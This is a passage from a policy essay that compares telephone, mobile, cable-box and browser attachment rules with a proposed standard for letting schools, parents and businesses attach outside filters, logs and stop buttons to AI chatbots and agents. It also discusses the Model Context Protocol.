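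Testing is harder when a filter is a model. It may judge the same message differently on different days, especially if its maker rents the model from another company that keeps updating it. Under the telephone rules, a certification body may not approve equipment for which no technical criteria exist. A similar rule for AI services would let a tester certify that a filter stays within the limits on load and access, but not that it keeps children safe, until someone has written a reliable test for that. The filter's label should make clear to schools and parents what has been certified and what has not.

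Frequent changes create a lot of work for the makers of controls. Suppose a filter works with four chatbots, and each chatbot's web page changes once a week. If the maker needs two hours to check each change by hand, the checks will take 416 hours a year, or about ten working weeks.

Marro and Torr (2025), in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, expect AI agents to make such work much cheaper, because an agent can adapt to a new format or use a web page as a person would. They also warn that an agent may leave out important fields without anyone noticing. In a filter, the missing field could contain the sentence the filter should have blocked. Advance notice and a test version would be safer than relying on the filter to adapt by itself.

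AI companies also do business under different conditions than Bell did. *Wireless Net Neutrality* (Ford, Koutsky and Spiwak, 2007) opposed extending the Carterfone ruling to mobile phones. It argued that the ruling suited a company that had a monopoly, made its own equipment and charged regulated prices. Regulators limited what Bell could earn from calls, so it had a reason to seek profits from equipment instead.

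AI providers compete and set their own prices. But they also sell their own harnesses and controls, and a flat subscription price can give them a reason to block outside software that increases use. The telephone comparison therefore supports stopping providers from favouring their own controls more than it supports regulating them like a telephone monopoly.

### A school asks for a filter, a log and a stop button

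Suppose a school buys chatbot subscriptions for 400 pupils aged 13 to 16, who use the chatbot's web page on school laptops. The school wants to install a browser extension that blocks requests for homework answers, logs conversations, and lets a teacher stop the chatbot during a lesson.

The provider should allow the filter. It runs on the school's side of the boundary and checks each question before it leaves the laptop, so it adds no requests. As a condition, the filter must either pass on any pupil's message that suggests a risk of suicide or immediately show the pupil where to get help. The draft permits this condition where the provider has a legal duty to respond to such messages, as in California.

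The log is harder to judge. It copies text that is already on the laptop, so it causes the provider none of the harms in the draft. But if each pupil sends 20 messages a day for 180 school days, the log will collect 1.44 million messages a year, including some that pupils would never show a teacher.

The provider should allow the log on condition that pupils see a notice whenever it is running, much as callers heard a tone under the FCC's 1947 ruling. The school may also need written permission if its contract forbids automatic copying. It could avoid most of the privacy problem by logging only blocked messages. If the filter blocked 1 percent of messages, the log would contain 14,400 a year.

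Part 68 has no equivalent of this notice because it has no separate rules for people who use a telephone that somebody else connected. The draft therefore needs an eighth part that requires notice to the people subject to a control, except in the rare cases that justify secret monitoring. This is workable because software can easily display an icon.

The extension can close the chatbot's page on a class's 30 laptops without the provider's help, but a pupil could continue on a phone. If the school proposes to solve this by giving teachers the pupils' passwords, the provider should refuse, because a teacher could then read a pupil's private conversations or write in the pupil's name.

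The draft standard should allow the button on the laptops, provided each teacher can stop only their own class. If the provider already lets business customers suspend accounts, the school could reasonably ask for the same function, but the draft would not make the provider build a new one.

If the provider refused the filter anyway, the school would have no regulator to complain to. Providers could fill this gap by naming an independent reviewer in their terms and agreeing to follow its decisions. The reviewer would have to work quickly, because a decision made after the school year ended would be of little use to these pupils.

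### Mobile phones

A right to attach can also lose much of its value after a regulator grants it. On mobile networks, Americans first had trouble getting the right. *The Next Frontier for Openness* (Noam, 2001) pointed out that European networks accepted any phone that met the common standard, while each American carrier decided which phones to approve. *Wireless Carterfone* (Wu, 2007) found that American carriers offered competitive prices but tightly controlled the design of phones and applications.

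In February 2007 Skype, an internet calling company, asked the FCC to apply the Carterfone ruling to mobile networks. CommLawBlog's *Cell phone users throw off your chains* (2007) lists the carriers' objections: they competed with one another, they did not make phones, and their customers shared radio spectrum, so one faulty phone could disrupt other people's service. The spectrum objection was the strongest because it concerned harm to others, though technical limits could have prevented much of it.

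FCC chairman Kevin Martin said in 2008 that new requirements would be "premature" because the industry was already opening up, according to TechRadar's *FCC opposes Skype's calls for open access*. Skype's petition remained pending for eight years. Microsoft, which had bought Skype, withdrew it in April 2015, according to the FCC's *Petition of Skype Communications S.A.R.L.* (2015).

In 2007, the FCC did give customers the right to use the phones and applications of their choice on one part of the spectrum, called the C Block. Verizon won nine of the block's 12 main licences. Carriers there could restrict a phone or application only if it broke published standards that were reasonably necessary to manage or protect the network. When a customer made a plausible complaint, the carrier had to prove that its standards were reasonable. But the FCC would presume that restrictions based on industry-wide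 standards were reasonable, according to FindLaw's *Network access requirements for Block C in the 746–757 and 776–787 MHz*. This gave an advantage to the companies that helped to write those standards.

The rule had some effect. Verizon had charged $30 a month to turn a phone into an internet hotspot, and some customers used outside apps to avoid the charge. *Statement of Commissioner Mignon L. Clyburn* (2012) mentions allegations that Verizon had asked a major app store to block its customers from getting these apps. In 2012 Verizon agreed to pay $1.25 million and allow the apps, according to Fierce Network's *Verizon to pay $1.25M to settle claims over blocking tethering apps*.

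The C Block rule also barred carriers from locking phones to their own networks, but the FCC has since made this ban much weaker. In 2019 it let Verizon lock phones for 60 days to combat fraud. In January 2026, the FCC's *Service Rules for the 698-746, 747-762 and 777-792 MHz Bands* (2026) suspended the ban for Verizon altogether. Verizon promised instead to follow an industry code that lets carriers keep prepaid phones locked for up to a year.

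In June, the FCC gave a small Kentucky carrier the same exemption in another order with the same title. It did so partly because the carrier leased spectrum from Verizon, and the FCC thought it would be anomalous to exempt only Verizon. Both exemptions last until the FCC adopts an industry-wide policy, for which it has set no date.

The FCC put Verizon's losses at hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and several police organisations supported the exemption. But the losses came from theft and fraud involving phones, not from damage to the network, and consumer groups argued that an exemption was a poor way to prevent fraud. People who depend on a right to attach should be wary when a temporary exception has no end date and is used to justify another.

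### Cable boxes

American cable customers could buy their own box instead of renting one from the cable company. The company supplied a security card, called a CableCARD, that let the customer's equipment display the company's encrypted channels (FCC, 2020).

By April 2016 the nine largest cable companies had put these cards in about 55 million of their own boxes. Devices that customers had bought from shops contained only 621,400 cards, according to Multichannel News' *CableCARDs in MSO-Supplied Boxes Hold Steady at 55M* (2016). That was about 1.1 percent of the total.

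In 2020 the FCC dropped its rules requiring cable companies to support the cards, saying that demand for devices bought in shops "never developed as anticipated" (quoted in Next TV's *FCC Abandons CableCARD, Navigation Devices Rule Review*). In 2013 the D.C. Circuit had thrown out an earlier set of related rules because the FCC had exceeded its powers in adopting some of them (FCC, 2025). An AI standard would need a clearer legal basis than those rules had.

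The figure may be low because most people were content to rent a box, or because buying and setting one up was too much trouble. The cards themselves evidently worked on a large scale, since cable companies used millions of them.

When very few people use a right, the regulator should find out why before concluding that nobody wants it. AI providers could help by publishing how many customers use outside controls and how many use the provider's own.

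### Ad blockers

Ad blockers had no legal right to run in Google's Chrome browser, but for years Google let them examine each request a web page made and cancel those that fetched advertisements. One blocker, Adblock Plus, had about 100 million users by the late 2010s.

In 2019 Google announced Manifest V3, a new set of rules for Chrome extensions. An extension now has to give Chrome its blocking rules in advance, and Chrome limits how many can be active. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, conclude that this substantially reduced what ad blockers could do, although Google did not ban any of them.

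Google said the change would make Chrome safer and faster. It had a reasonable case, because the old system gave malicious extensions the same broad access as legitimate ones. Researchers had also found that about 90 percent of the request-blocking rules in the most common list went unused in typical browsing. Extension developers still disagree about how much blocking power they lost.

Firefox, a competing browser, kept the old interface, and the ad blocker uBlock Origin still has all its functions there. Chrome users can get those functions back only by changing browsers. Google is a major seller of the advertising that ad blockers remove, so it had a commercial reason to limit them.

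A provider could weaken outside AI controls without removing any of them from its approved list. For example, it might let filters check only the first 200 words of each answer.

### What MCP secures

The best-known open interface for AI is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024. It is a common format that AI applications use to request data or actions from other services, such as a calendar. Developers adapt each product to the format once, so connecting 20 applications to 50 services takes 70 adaptations instead of up to 1,000 separate connections.

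*Open Protocols Can Prevent AI Monopolies* (Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) reports that by July 2025 developers had made more than 5,000 MCP servers, the programs that open a service to AI applications.

Anyone can use the format and run their own software with it. A gym that runs its own AI agent could place a control between the agent and the booking calendar to limit cancellations to ten an hour. If the gym later switched models, it could keep the same control.

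But if a provider hosts the agent, the provider decides which MCP servers the agent may call, so the gym's control would work only if the provider accepted it. MCP also gives no access to the conversation between a person and a chatbot, so it would not help a parent who wants to filter the chatbot's answers.

A service can also limit what it makes available through MCP. When Moure and colleagues wrote in 2025, OpenAI did not let outside developers read ChatGPT's stored memories about a user, even with that user's consent. Moure and colleagues also considered MCP's security weak, partly because developers still had to set up separate checks for each server on who was connecting and what they were allowed to do.

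*Protocols and Power* (Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) distinguishes permission to read data from permission to act. A monitor needs only permission to read, while a stop button needs permission to act. The paper suggests that regulation may be needed to secure both, as in Europe, where banks must open their systems to licensed companies.

### Signs of the same problems in AI

Gamba and colleagues compared ad blockers with spam filters, recommendation systems and automated financial advisers. They concluded that users could keep challenging a company's technical choices if they could observe what the service did, run their own software on systems the company did not control, and object through a formal procedure. These three conditions are useful for checking AI services, though four cases can't prove that they hold generally.

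Outsiders can observe only part of what an AI service does. When a provider runs an agent, normally only the provider can read all the requests the agent sends to its tools. Customers can run their own MCP software, but most agents run on providers' computers.

The procedure for objecting is also incomplete. In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body whose governing board consists of Amazon's cloud business, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anyone can propose a technical change, and the discussions are public. But user groups have no formal place in the foundation, and nobody can appeal against a technical decision on the grounds that it harms users.

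By contrast, the council that publishes Part 68's technical limits must have balanced membership, and people who object to a proposed limit can take their case to the FCC. The comparison may be slightly unfair to the foundation, because the main board powers that Gamba and colleagues describe concern money, strategy and membership, and these are only indirect evidence of how the board would handle a technical dispute about a filter.

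Some warning signs from older networks are already visible. Providers withhold material that a control might need, such as a model's full reasoning, and Anthropic changed its rules on outside harnesses several times in 2026. It is harder to tell whether few people use outside controls, as happened with cable boxes, because no comparable figures are public.

Marro and Torr are more optimistic. They argue that a company can't effectively close its service to outside software, because a capable AI agent can use any screen that a person can use. That ability may help a filter that reads a chatbot's web page, but the filter still can't read anything the provider keeps off the page. The provider can also close the customer's account.

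To help keep the standard from gradually weakening, the draft could have each exception expire after 12 months unless the independent reviewer renewed it. It could also require providers to publish how many outside controls they had accepted, refused and disconnected.

A provider's own filters and monitors would also have to use the same interface as outside ones, so that any new limit would affect both. This requirement would not be enough by itself, since cable companies used the same cards as independent makers and still supplied almost all cable boxes.
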